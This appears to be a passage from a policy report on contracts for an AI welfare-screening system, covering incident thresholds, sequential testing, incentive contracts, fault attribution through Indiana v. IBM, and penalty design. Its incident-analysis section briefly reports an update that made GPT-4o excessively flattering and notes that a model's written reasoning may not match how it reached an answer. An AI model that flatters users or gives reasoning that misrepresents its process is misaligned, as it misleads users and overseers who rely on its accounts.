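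This test is very demanding. A vendor exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of processing 30,000 applications without an incident. Even a vendor ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. The staged rollout described earlier has the opposite weakness. After 10,000 clean applications, the true rate could still be three times the limit. A good vendor would have a clean first stage 37 percent of the time and a bad one 14 percent.

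### Injury rates in construction

Buyers of construction work already choose contractors by a rate of this kind. The total recordable incident rate, or TRIR, is the number of work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, or that meet certain other criteria, per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 full-time workers. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) tests how informative the rate is, using monthly records from ten construction firms over 15 years. The paper gives the total as 3.26 trillion work hours, but that would mean about 11 million full-time workers at each firm, so the real figure is probably in the billions.

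Researchers fitted a statistical model to each firm's history and tested how well it predicted later injury rates. The best model succeeded in only 2 to 4 percent of trials, so they concluded that the rate is 96 to 98 percent random. They needed at least 100 months of data to predict a firm's rate reasonably well. They also found no link between a firm's injury rate and its deaths, and they advise buyers not to use the rate to choose contractors or set incentives.

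A year of injury data can be too little to tell two firms apart. In an invented example from Hallowell and colleagues, one firm has seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, with a 95 percent range of 0.69 to 2.95. Another has 24 injuries in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8, with a range of 0.54 to 1.19. Hallowell and colleagues consider the two records statistically indistinguishable, although the first firm's rate is nearly twice the second's. By the same method, ten serious incidents in 100,000 applications are consistent with a true average of about five to 18.

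The 96 to 98 percent figure describes how one firm's rate moves over time. If a firm's safety barely changed, almost all of that movement would be chance, even if ten-year rates separated safe firms from dangerous ones very well. Prediction improves after 100 months, which suggests that there is a real signal to detect. The study found no link with deaths, but deaths are so rare that ten firms' records might not reveal a link that exists. The study gives a buyer good reason to distrust a single year's rate, but less reason to ignore a ten-year record.

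### Ways to get more evidence

Pooling cases is the simplest remedy. Two years of the benefits agency's applications, or one year from two agencies of the same size, would reduce both kinds of error to about 3 percent. Pooling years delays the verdict, though, and the vendor may change the system in the meantime. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of six companies that sell access to AI models, found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or promised notice of changes. Anthropic commits to 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but only in documentation that it can rewrite. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that infrastructure changes a few times a year can alter the same model's output.

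For payment purposes, the agency can count incidents from different model versions together, because the vendor is responsible for every version it ran. But a combined count can hide a recent rise in incidents. A vendor with five incidents in year one and 20 in year two has 25 in total, below the trigger of 29, although its current system may have an incident rate twice the limit. The agency should keep a separate count from the date of each reported model change.

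Pooling cases across agencies allows an earlier judgment but can hide a badly served office. Suppose 50 county offices each process 2,000 applications a year under a shared limit of ten incidents. If one county has four incidents and the others have ten between them, the total of 14 could plausibly be chance, so it triggers nothing. Yet a vendor whose true rate is at the limit would cause four or more incidents in a given county only about once in 17,000 years, and in at least one of the 50 about once in 350 years. A joint contract can therefore include a second trigger for a single office at very little risk to a good vendor.

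Near misses are more common than serious incidents. If reviewers stop ten wrongful refusals for each serious incident that gets through, the good vendor produces about 100 near misses a year and the bad vendor 200, and chance will almost never make one look like the other. But the count also rises when reviewers become more alert, and Hallowell and colleagues' data on deaths cast doubt on the old assumption that minor and severe events occur in fixed ratios. These are further reasons to investigate a jump in near misses without charging the vendor for it.

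Random re-checks can measure ordinary wrongful refusals quite precisely. Suppose 9 percent of the agency's refusals are improper and reviewers re-check 1,000 at random, which takes about half a year of one reviewer's time. If the penalty starts at 106 errors, a vendor with that error rate pays it about 5 percent of the time, and a vendor with a 12 percent rate avoids it about 8 percent of the time. The agency can therefore detect a rise of a third in ordinary errors, while a full year's count of serious incidents barely detects a doubling. Re-checking every file would not remove chance from the serious count, because the year's applicants are a sample of the people the system might have handled.

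The agency can also test the system on invented applications with known answers. It can choose difficult ones, such as applications from households with irregular earnings. If the good vendor's system fails 2 percent of these and the bad vendor's fails 4 percent, 1,000 test cases should produce about 20 and 40 failures respectively. That distinguishes the two vendors about as well as 200,000 real applications would. Writing realistic files takes work, and the vendor may learn to recognise them. The test also covers only the problems its writers thought of.

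Finally, the agency can watch the count as it grows instead of waiting for the end of the year. Doing this naively is dangerous. If the agency tests the vendor every month with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, the good vendor has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score of how much better the bad vendor's rate explains the record than the good vendor's does. After k incidents, at a point when the good vendor would expect m, the score is

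score = 2ᵏ · e^(−m)

Each incident doubles the score, and each clean application lowers it slightly. By Ville's inequality, a good vendor's score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the agency checks it. The agency could act at six incidents in the first 10,000 applications, 12 in the first 50,000, or 19 in the first 100,000. A vendor ten times over the limit would reach a score of 20 after about 5,000 applications, or 18 days, plus the 30 days without income that make a wrongful refusal serious. But the agency would need 19 incidents to act at the end of the year instead of 16, so it would miss a moderately bad vendor more often.

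### Payment as a statistical test

The trigger is in effect a hypothesis test, and its error rates determine how much money the contract must put at risk. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) makes this connection exact in a model where a buyer hires a company to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The buyer cannot see how much training data the company paid for, so it pays according to the classifier's accuracy on a set of test cases.

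Suppose that careful work costs a vendor D more than careless work, and that the vendor loses an amount B if it fails the test. Let α be the chance that the test wrongly fails a careful vendor, and β the chance that it passes a careless one. A careful vendor keeps B with probability 1 − α, and a careless one with probability β. Careful work is the more profitable choice when

B · (1 − α − β) ≥ D, or B ≥ D / (1 − α − β)

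The smallest workable B therefore comes from the test with the smallest α + β. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, that test pays the vendor whenever the observed result is more likely to come from careful work than from careless work. Saig and colleagues prove that when the vendor has only these two options, no other payment scheme can motivate careful work with a smaller maximum payment. If every result is just as likely from careless work as from careful work, no finite B is enough.

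For the benefits agency, with careful work producing the good vendor's rate and careless work the bad vendor's, the formula gives these multiples.

| Applications judged | Penalty starts at | Careful vendor penalised | Careless vendor escapes | Money at risk, as a multiple of the cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 2% | 86% | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 26% | 41% | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 5% | 16% | 1.26 |
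| 100,000 | 15 | 8% | 10% | 1.23 |
| 200,000 | 29 | 3% | 3% | 1.07 |

An agency with few cases can in principle make up for weak evidence with a bigger penalty. At 10,000 applications, though, the trigger that needs the least money would penalise a careful vendor about one year in four. The formula ignores risk aversion, but a small integrator would charge more to cover the risk or decline to bid.

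Saig and colleagues' experiments also show the danger of unrealistic limits. Accuracy fell a little when the buyer slightly underestimated what the company could achieve, but it collapsed when the buyer overestimated this even slightly, because the company could not earn the payment and so bought as little data as possible. If the benefits agency's vendor could not get below 40 incidents a year even with its best efforts, a trigger of 16 would penalise it almost every year, and it would gain nothing by being careful.

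When the vendor has more than two options, finding the best pass-or-fail contract can be computationally intractable. But on a database of real training results, a single threshold was optimal in more than 85 percent of cases, and restricting the buyer to simple contracts generally raised the money required by less than 1 percent.

An agency rarely knows what careful work costs its vendor. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) showed that a buyer can write a contract with only an upper bound on that cost, and that such contracts are only slightly more expensive than those based on the exact cost. For a conversational task, the best such contract paid nothing for poor answers, a fixed amount for ordinary ones and extra for exceptional ones.

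Checking also costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the source of the earlier experiment that checked only short answers, studies this cost. In one example, work worth $2 costs the provider $1 and checking it costs another $1, so the buyer gains nothing even if the contract works perfectly. Saig and colleagues consider it unrealistic to save money through random checks by promising an enormous reward for passing an inspection and then almost never inspecting, though this could work in theory. One of their fixes is to let an inspection only reduce the payment, which suits an agency that pays in full unless a re-check finds errors.

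All of these contracts have a fixed length, but a dissatisfied agency may leave early. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) showed that the option to leave can undo the incentive. If the contract pays only for a perfect record and the client leaves after the first failure, the provider receives nothing when the client leaves, so it has no reason to use a more expensive model. Paying for each success also fails when the client stops after the first one. On a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 percent of the time and cost about $27, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50 percent of the time and cost about $8. If the client stops at the first success, the provider earns more by using the cheaper model.

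Their solution uses the same kind of running score as the sequential test above. When the client leaves, the provider receives a fixed sum if the record so far fits the good model at least as well as the cheap one, and nothing otherwise. If the buyer doesn't know how either model performs, it can build a similar score from the provider's promised service level. A contract designed to deter the use of one cheap Claude model also deterred the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard, though the data came from only 50 tasks. The theory assumes that the buyer has enough bargaining power to impose such terms.

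Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, reverse the score so that it rises with evidence of good performance. The vendor pays to enter and receives a payment each time the score reaches a new milestone. A bad vendor reaches a score of 20 with probability at most 1 in 20, so promising $1 million at that level costs the agency at most $50,000 on average if the vendor is bad. An entry fee of $50,000 therefore makes the scheme unprofitable for bad vendors, whenever they choose to stop. At the benefits agency, a vendor exactly at the limit would need about 98,000 applications on average, or about a year's worth, to reach a score of 20 against the bad vendor's rate.

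The entry cost matters in any competition that ends in a large prize. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), the work that Chugg and colleagues extend, compares such contracts with the 5 percent test that drug regulators use. If entering costs less than 5 percent of the reward for passing, even a company whose product does nothing gains on average by entering. A small pilot is easier to pass by luck. If the benefits agency promised full rollout to any vendor with a clean first 10,000 applications, a bad vendor would win about one time in seven. It would profit on average from trying unless the pilot cost it more than about a seventh of what the rollout would earn.

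## Deciding who caused an incident

Even when a year's count of serious incidents is too high to be luck, the vendor may not be the cause. The benefits agency supplies the data, writes the rules and signs the refusals. A model developer that is not a party to the contract can also change how the system behaves. Attribution means working out how much the vendor, the agency and the developer each contributed to a result. The agency can reconstruct individual refusals or estimate the vendor's effect on the overall error rate, and it will probably need to do both.

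### Six explanations for one refusal

Suppose that this time nobody notices for two months that the system read the father's one-off payment of $2,400 as a monthly wage, so the refusal becomes a serious incident. At least six things could have gone wrong.

| Possible cause | What happened | Record that would show it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It received a complete file and still treated the payment as monthly | The full input and output, and repeat runs of the same version on the same file | Integrator and developer |
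| Integrator's settings | The software around the model cut off page two of the employer's letter, which called the payment one-off | A log of what the software passed to the model, and dated copies of the settings | Integrator |
| Agency's data | The payroll feed listed the payment under the code for monthly wages | A copy of the feed as it stood on the day of the decision | Agency |
| Caseworker | The screen showed a warning, and the official approved the refusal in eight seconds | A log of what the screen showed and which documents the official opened | Agency or integrator |
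| Policy change | A new rule on one-off payments began on the 1st, and the system applied the old one until the 20th | The dated guidance, the notice to the vendor and the date of the software change | Both |
| Unannounced update | The developer replaced the model, and the new version reads pay slips differently | The version number on each decision, the developer's change log, and a fixed set of test files run before and after | Developer, and the agency if it runs the tests |

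In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe an incident as the result of a chain of causes. System factors, such as training data or the integrator's standing instructions, make an error more likely. Contextual factors, such as a bad document or a broken tool, trigger it. The chain ends in a cognitive error, which is an observable failure to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. "The system misread the payment" describes only the cognitive error, so an investigation that stops there will almost always blame the model.

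To trace earlier causes, an investigator can replay the case and change one thing at a time. A model may answer differently on each run, so one replay proves little. If the current version refuses the father in 40 runs out of 100 and last month's version refuses him in 2, the update is a probable cause. If correcting the payroll code brings the current version down to 3 refusals, the feed is a probable cause too. Both pass the test in the European Commission's draft guidance, because the harm would probably not have occurred if either had been absent. The test does not show how to divide the blame between them.

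Replaying an incident requires the exact model version, its settings and the surrounding software. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set up secure access for investigators. A model's written reasoning can also help, though it does not always match how the model reached its answer. Sometimes even the developer is unsure of the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company's best guess was that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, had combined to cause the problem.

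Developers may also delete logs before anyone knows they matter. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. A wrongful refusal becomes serious only after 30 days without income, so a developer on that schedule could delete its record of the refusal just as the refusal becomes serious.

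### Indiana v. IBM

Indiana and IBM spent nine years in court over who had caused a welfare system to fail. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise how it decided who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid and cash welfare. Applicants would use a website or call centre and no longer need to meet a caseworker. About 1,500 state employees moved to IBM's subcontractors, but the state kept control of policy and final eligibility decisions.

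The contract listed eight standards for judging IBM's work, including audit results and the state's satisfaction. It also set damages for missing specific targets, according to the Indiana Court of Appeals in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2014). A missed rollout milestone cost IBM between $150,000 and $350,000, while most other missed targets cost between $500 and $5,000. The strictest measures of processing accuracy were to start only when the system covered all 92 counties, but it reached 59, so they never applied.

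Calls went unanswered and applications ran late as soon as the first 12 counties switched over in October 2007. IBM blamed the recession, the floods of 2008, a new state health insurance plan that drew far more applications than the state had forecast, and the state's design, which had cut back face-to-face meetings. The state blamed IBM, and in March 2009 sent it a list of 36 problems, including long waits, wrongly labelled documents and mail that never arrived. IBM replied that 21 of the 36 did not relate to any performance measure in the contract and that six more concerned measures not yet in force.

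Indiana announced in October 2009 that it was ending its contract with IBM, under which it paid about $437 million in all. Governor Mitch Daniels, who had launched the project, said that IBM had tried hard but that the project was "a flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice."

Each side sued the other in May 2010. After a six-week trial with 92 witnesses, Judge David Dreyer wrote that "Neither party deserves to win this case", Law360 (2012) reported. He found that IBM had not committed a material breach, one serious enough to justify ending the contract for cause. IBM had consistently met 19 of 24 indicators. It had missed the timeliness targets but paid the agreed damages, which the judge treated as a substitute for performance. He awarded IBM $52 million, and later $10.6 million in interest.

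The Court of Appeals reversed the finding on breach. In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court, in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, reached the same result on different grounds. The contract let the state terminate over a series of breaches that were material together, even if no single one was, and the court found such a series. Under the contract, damages for missed targets did not limit the state's right to terminate.

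The court rejected all of IBM's explanations without working out how much each had contributed to the delays:

- **Recession:** the contract assumed that there would be none, but IBM could get relief only through a formal change request, and it made none.
- **Floods:** IBM had to give notice that they were affecting its work, and it gave none.
- **Insurance applications:** the state had already paid IBM extra to handle them.
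- **The state's design:** IBM had agreed to build it.

The damages raised another question of cause, because the state claimed the extra cost of the hybrid system it had adopted to replace IBM's. The hybrid system had more local staff and more face-to-face contact. A new trial judge awarded the state $128 million, the most the contract allowed. The state owed IBM $49.5 million for subcontracts and equipment it had taken over, and $311,096 for extra work. That left IBM owing $78,178,109, which the Indiana Supreme Court affirmed in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019).

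Justice Slaughter dissented on the damages, arguing that IBM had never agreed to build the hybrid system, so the state's decision to switch to it had caused the extra cost. He would have applied the contract's $3 million cap on indirect losses to that cost. The state would then have owed IBM about $47 million unless it proved other losses.

According to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, courts rarely decide claims of this kind. Agencies therefore have few rulings to rely on and should settle as much as they can in the contract.

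### Estimating the vendor's share of a change

The recession also affected the 33 Indiana counties that never moved to the new system. The state alleged in its complaint that IBM's counties had done worse than the others, but the courts did not decide the case on that comparison.

The standard method is difference-in-differences. Suppose half of the benefits agency's offices adopt the screening system, and reviewers re-check a sample of decisions in every office before and after the adoption.

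| | Errors before | Errors after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices using the system | 6% | 4% | −2 points |
| Other offices | 6% | 5% | −1 point |

The vendor's effect is the first change minus the second:

(4 − 6) − (5 − 6) = −1 point

Suppose a vendor's offices and a comparison group start with the same error rate, and errors then fall by two percentage points in the vendor's offices and one point in the others. Something else, perhaps a simpler application form, cut errors by one point everywhere, so the vendor gets credit only for the other point. If its offices handle 50,000 applications a year, it has prevented about 500 wrong decisions, while a before-and-after comparison would credit it with 1,000. The method also protects the vendor when errors rise for reasons outside its control. If a recession pushed errors up to 8 percent in its offices and 9 percent elsewhere, it would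 still earn credit for one point.

Such estimates need a lot of data because all four error rates come from samples. If reviewers re-check 1,000 files for each rate, the one-point estimate has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 30,000 files in total, which would take one reviewer 15 years at the pace assumed earlier. The benefits agency could use the comparison to find out who caused a large change, but it should not pay the vendor for each point of change.

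Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, applied the method to Indiana, using records of nearly 3 million benefit recipients. In simplified form, they estimated

log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + b·D + population controls + noise

where D is 1 in a county once IBM's system is running there and 0 otherwise. The county effect absorbs whatever always sets one county apart from another, and the month effect absorbs whatever hits them all at once, such as a recession. What is left, b, is the effect of the system. One year after the switch, enrolment had fallen by 15 percent in food stamps, 24 percent in cash welfare and 4 percent in Medicaid, relative to the other counties. Enrolment is not an error rate, and some of the people who left may not have qualified. But those who lost benefits at renewal were needier than average, so the system was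 probably turning away many who did.

The method assumes that the two groups of counties would have followed the same trend if neither had changed systems. Wu and Meyer found that food stamp enrolment in the two groups had moved almost in parallel over the 18 years before the switch. They left out Marion and Lake, the two most populous counties, as poor matches for any county that switched. The counties that switched were poorer and more rural than the rest, but the method works despite such differences in level, provided that the trends match.

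Even a good comparison between counties would not have settled who was to blame. Every county that switched got the state's design and IBM's execution together, so the estimate combines the effects of both. IBM also helped process applications under the old procedures in the other counties, so anything it did badly everywhere would cancel out in the comparison.

A staggered rollout, in which offices switch in waves, gives the agency comparison offices while still letting every office eventually get the system. Indiana rolled out in three waves but avoided its biggest counties at first. The benefits agency could instead draw lots for the order, so that the early offices are not the easiest ones. It should compare each wave only with offices that have not yet switched. If an office that switched a year ago is still improving, using it as a comparison makes the next wave look worse than it is.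 Wu and Meyer found this bias small in Indiana, where all three waves came within seven months.

The agency has to measure the baseline before launch, because the old process no longer exists afterwards. A one-year baseline is risky because agencies tend to buy new systems after unusually bad years, and the next year would often be better anyway. A three-year average reduces the credit the new system gets for that improvement.

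**Case mix** can change even when the vendor's work does not. The agency can adjust for it by calculating how many incidents to expect from the cases that actually arrived:

expected incidents = sum over groups of (applications × baseline rate)

In the earlier example, 30,000 applicants with irregular earnings account for nine serious incidents a year and the other 70,000 for one. If the first group doubles and the second shrinks to 40,000, the expected number rises from 10 to 18.6, so a vendor with 19 incidents is performing about as well as before. Adjusting a single limit to the caseload in this way avoids the small numbers that come with a separate limit for each group. The agency must sort applicants using facts from before the decision. If the system's own output helps decide who counts as irregular, wrongly labeling people as irregular raises the number of incidents the vendor is allowed.

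### Contract terms for shared responsibility

Each side should have to keep the records it controls. The benefits agency's definition already counts a missing log against the vendor, and a missing log should count against the agency too. Reviewers presume that the software mishandled the file if the integrator cannot show what the model received, and that the screen carried a warning if the agency cannot show what the official saw. The agency can add an incident until 180 days after the contract year ends, and a dispute can take about 50 more days, so logs from the first day of the year must last about 20 months. The logs contain applicants' private details, so the agency should restrict who can read them.

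**A shared-fault table.** The two sides can agree before signing how much of an incident to charge to the vendor.

| What the reviewers find | Share charged to the vendor |
|---|---|
| The model or the integrator's software mishandled a correct and complete file | 1 |
| The developer changed the model without notice, and the new version made the error | 1 |
| The system presented a wrong refusal as routine, and an official signed it | 1 |
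| The agency's data were wrong, but a document in the file contradicted them | 0.5 |
| The system gave a clear warning, and the official signed without opening the file | 0.25 |
| The agency's data were wrong, and nothing in the file revealed it | 0 |
| The agency announced a rule change later than the contract required | 0 |

The third row matters most. If an official's signature alone reduced the vendor's share, the vendor would gain by sending every refusal for a quick signature.

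Suppose 18 serious incidents occur in a year. Nine count in full, four at half, four at a quarter and one not at all, so the vendor's total is 12. The agency cannot compare this total with the trigger of 16, because that figure came from counting every incident in full. If the shares typically remove a third of the count, a vendor that used to average ten incidents would now average about seven, so the trigger has to come down too. The agency should still publish all 18, since the families lost their income whoever was at fault.

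**Independent investigation.** The agency's reviewers can sort most cases with the table, but they have an interest in finding that the agency did nothing wrong. The jointly chosen reviewer who settles disputes should therefore also investigate critical incidents, with a right to replay cases on the original version. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as nascent, and cite 2024 work by Mylius that used language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports. These suggestions could give an investigator a useful list to check, but they are too weak a basis for deciding a fee.

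The contract can name the exact model version and forbid switching to a new version until it has run on the same test files as the old one. This makes the cause of an incident easier to trace, but it delays improvements and security fixes, and the developer may retire the old version anyway. An emergency exception that allows testing up to a week after the change would cover most urgent fixes.

After each update, the agency should record the new version's results on the test files as the reference for later investigations. It should adjust the incident limit only for changes that it controls, such as a new eligibility rule, or that neither side controls, such as a different mix of applicants. If the limit rose whenever an update made the system worse, the vendor could avoid a penalty by releasing a worse version. The agency should also wait until renewal to tighten the limit after a good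 update, because otherwise each improvement would reduce the vendor's margin.

**Pass-through terms.** The integrator is responsible for the developer's changes, so it needs matching terms in its contract with the developer. GSA's clause extends some duties to developers that handle government data, including notice of certain changes, but it does not require them to share a penalty. The integrator should ask for version numbers, longer log storage, replay access and a share of any penalty when an unannounced update causes incidents. Because the integrator is usually a small customer, it will probably get version numbers and longer log storage more easily than money.

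### The vendors' objection

Vendors say that under such terms they would pay for the agency's mistakes. The Indiana case supports their argument, because the courts charged IBM for delays that a recession and the state's flawed design had probably made worse. Justice Slaughter predicted that vendors would respond by refusing to work for the state or charging a risk premium.

One reply is that IBM had ways to protect itself and did not use them. A contract can give the benefits agency's vendor similar protection by letting it report any agency action that it expects to raise errors and ask for a higher limit. The deadline for reporting should run from the day the vendor learns of the action, because the agency might change its payroll feed without telling anyone. Such a clause would not have helped IBM with the state's design, which IBM knew about when it signed. A vendor in that position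 should ask for changes before signing or decline the work.

Another reply is that the limit already allows for the agency's ordinary mistakes. If the agency sets the limit from past files, those files include the errors its staff and data usually cause, so the vendor loses money only if the agency gets worse. But the agency may well get worse, and the system may be part of the reason. Officials who see hundreds of correct recommendations in a row tend to stop checking. Both sides share the blame for that, since the vendor designs the screen and the agency sets the workload. The log of review times would show when officials stopped checking.

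Some risk will remain, and Justice Slaughter is probably right that vendors will charge for it. If a vendor expects to lose $100,000 a year to the agency's mistakes, it will add at least that much to its price. The agency would then pay for those mistakes in advance, whether or not they happened, and would have less reason to prevent them.

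## Setting the fees and penalties

Vendors charge for carrying risk, so the agency should put no more of the price at risk than it needs to. The smallest sum that works depends on how much more likely a careless vendor is to lose it than a careful one. Safety work, such as testing every update on difficult cases, pays for itself when

money at risk × (chance of losing it without the work − chance of losing it with the work) > cost of the work

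In Saig and colleagues' model, a penalty motivates safety work only if the work reduces the vendor's expected penalty by at least what the work costs. Suppose the benefits agency withholds $1 million of the $10 million price until it has a final count of serious incidents, and the vendor forfeits the money if the count reaches 16. By the earlier Poisson figures, a vendor with twice the permitted incident rate would lose it in about 84 percent of years, and a vendor at the limit in about 5 percent. Reducing incidents to the limit would therefore save the vendor an average of about $790,000 a year. If the safety work costs $900,000 a year, a vendor that cares only about profit will skip it and expect to lose the withheld money in most years.

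The rule does not show whether the work is worth buying, and the agency ultimately pays for it because bidders include it in their prices. If $500,000 of testing cuts serious incidents from 20 a year to ten, each one avoided costs $50,000, which looks expensive if the testing has no other benefit. If the same testing also cuts improper refusals from 12 percent to 9 percent of the agency's 30,000 refusals, it prevents 900 ordinary errors, at about $550 each.

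An agency rarely knows what the safety work costs. It can ask each bidder for two prices, one with a limit of 10 serious incidents a year and one with a limit of 20, and use the difference as an estimate. A bidder that guesses the purpose may inflate the difference, but the agency would then make too much of the fee depend on safety rather than too little.

### One threshold or a sliding scale

With a single threshold, the 16th incident costs the vendor $1 million. Both sides then have a strong reason to fight over whether one family went 29 days without income or 30. The agency could instead deduct $100,000 for each incident after the tenth, up to the same $1 million. The vendor's average loss per year would be:

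| Vendor's true average of serious incidents | Single threshold at 16 | Sliding scale from the 11th |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost nothing | $2,000 |
| 10 | $49,000 | $125,000 |
| 15 | $432,000 | $492,000 |
| 20 | $843,000 | $823,000 |

The single threshold gives a bad vendor slightly more reason to reach the limit. The sliding scale gives a vendor already at the limit more reason to keep improving, since going from ten incidents to five saves it $123,000 rather than $49,000. It also reduces the amount at stake in each disputed case from $1 million to $100,000. But under the sliding scale a good vendor loses money to bad luck much more often, and it will charge more to cover that risk. The sliding scale is probably better for a first contract, because neither side yet knows the system's true incident rate and a single threshold set in the wrong place would do more damage.

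### Why the incentive collapses in small contracts

In a contract a tenth the size, the agency pays $1 million for 10,000 applications and withholds $100,000. It expects one serious incident a year from a good vendor and two from a bad one, so it sets the threshold at four. The bad vendor loses the withhold in 14 percent of years and the good one in 2 percent. A vendor therefore has reason to spend only about $12,000 on safety work to avoid losing the withhold. The withhold is a tenth of what it was in the larger contract, but the incentive is more than 60 times smaller.

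If safety work also cost a tenth as much, say $50,000, the agency would need to put about $400,000 at risk, or 40 percent of the price. But much of the work doesn't shrink with the caseload, because testing an update takes about as long for 10,000 applicants as for 100,000. If the safety work still cost $500,000, the agency would have to put $4 million at risk on a $1 million contract.

A small agency does better to tie the penalty to ordinary wrongful refusals, which are common enough to measure. In the earlier example of 1,000 re-checked refusals, a vendor with a 12 percent error rate pays the penalty about 92 percent of the time, and one with a 9 percent rate pays it about 5 percent of the time. The same $100,000 penalty now gives a vendor reason to spend up to about $87,000 on the safety work needed to get from the higher rate to the lower one. However, the re-checks take a reviewer half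 a year, a significant expense on a $1 million contract, and ordinary errors are only a partial guide to serious ones.

### Choosing among the devices

An agency can put money at risk in several ways while the contract runs.

| Device | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for beating a target | Common results that the vendor could improve beyond the required standard | Both sides come to treat it as ordinary pay |
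| Withhold | Harm that takes months to appear | The vendor must do without the cash |
| Fee reduction in tiers of severity | Rare and varied failures that need judgement | An official has to be willing to use it |
| Liquidated damages | Frequent, simple breaches, such as outages and late reports | The sum cannot exceed a reasonable forecast of the loss |
| Contract extension as a reward | Quality that the contract cannot specify | No effect in the final year, or if the agency cannot leave |
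| Past-performance record | Vendors with many government customers | Ratings are often late or lenient |

A $9 million contract with a $1 million bonus offers the same possible payments as a $10 million contract with a $1 million withhold. A withhold suits the minimum standard the agency will accept, and a bonus is for work beyond it. An agency that adds a bonus to an unchanged price for work it was already entitled to pays more for the same work.

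The delay in payment also costs the vendor money. The benefits agency can add incidents to the count until 180 days after the contract year ends, so the vendor waits about a year, on average, for each withheld dollar. A vendor that borrows at 8 percent would pay about $80,000 in interest on the $1 million, even with a perfect record.

An agency can also put money at risk by tying a contract extension to results. If the vendor earns a 10 percent profit, another year of the $10 million contract is worth $1 million to it. Extending only when the count stays below 16 adds about as much incentive as the withhold does, provided the vendor believes the agency would otherwise leave. A poor rating can cost the vendor even more if other agencies read it, as the earlier evidence on procurement officials' choices suggests, but the vendor has to guess the amount.

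### Limits on the size of a penalty

US courts enforce liquidated damages only if they are a reasonable forecast of the loss from a breach, not a punishment. This is a tight limit for a benefits agency because its own loss from a wrongful refusal is small. Suppose the review, appeal hearing and correction cost it $3,000 per incident. Ten extra serious incidents would then justify $30,000 in damages, less than 4 percent of the incentive that the withhold provides. The family loses far more, but it is not a party to the contract. If the agency's own rules required it to compensate families, it could probably include that money in the forecast.

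Lawful charges can also be too small to matter. Most of the missed targets in Indiana's welfare contract cost IBM no more than $5,000 each, and a $5,000 charge justifies spending at most $5,000 to avoid it.

An incentive fee avoids the forecast rule more easily, because the vendor has no right to the fee before earning it. But in one US case, in a ruling that set no precedent, judges were not persuaded that the government could lawfully use a negative incentive, which takes money away for poor performance. The benefits agency would therefore face less legal risk offering $9 million and up to $1 million more for meeting the incident limit than promising $10 million and then fining the vendor.

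Vendors also raise their prices. Under the single threshold, a vendor at the limit expects to lose about $50,000 a year through bad luck. By the risk formula given earlier, the small and very cautious firm in that example would want nearly $50,000 more for bearing the risk, and the formula probably understates how much such a firm dislikes a rare large loss. With interest, the total comes to about $180,000, or 1.8 percent of the price.

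The US Energy Department has openly accepted this trade. It pays private companies to run its nuclear weapons laboratories, and its contractors at Los Alamos could earn up to $66.9 million in fees in fiscal year 2013. Jacobson, writing in the trade press, reports that the department set the fees this high because taking over a troubled site was risky. An official he quotes expected contractors to ask for less risk or liability in return for lower fees.

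A firm also cannot pay more than it has. If the benefits agency's integrator makes $800,000 a year on the contract, losing a $1 million withhold takes the whole year's profit and $200,000 of its capital. A $5 million penalty gives a firm with $1 million in assets no more reason to be careful than a $1 million penalty would. With a withhold, the agency already has the money and doesn't need to collect it, but the firm must still meet its payroll without it. Small firms will expect this and not bid, so the agency will have fewer bidders and its threat to leave will be weaker.

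### The Energy Department's safety clause

A formula handles rare and varied failures badly, so the Energy Department lets an official set the size of the penalty within set bands. Its standard clause for the companies that manage its sites, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), makes the whole fee for each evaluation period depend on meeting safety, health, environmental and security requirements. The contracting officer can cut the fee without the contractor's agreement.

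| Degree of failure | Cut in the period's fee | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26 to 100 percent | A failure that caused a worker's serious injury or death, or could reasonably be expected to |
| Second | 11 to 26 percent | An injury or exposure, actual or narrowly avoided, with minor long-term effects |
| Third | Up to 11 percent | Leaving known problems unfixed, or failing to report an event |

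The clause covers failures that could have killed someone as well as those that did. That matters for the sizing rule, because a contractor that neglects safety is much more likely to have a dangerous failure than a fatal one. The officer must consider mitigating factors, including how much control the contractor had over the event, what steps it took to prevent the event, and whether it found the problem itself. The total cut cannot exceed the fee for the period, and a contractor that has already been paid more than the reduced fee must return the difference.

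The Department of Energy's *Part 942* (2026) contains a parallel clause for its other contracts, with the same three bands. Under these rules, the contracting officer needs the agreement of the head of the contracting activity before cutting a fee, and also before deciding not to cut one for a failure that would otherwise justify it. Most procurement rules require approval only for imposing a penalty. An agency worried that its officials are reluctant to penalise vendors could copy the second requirement.

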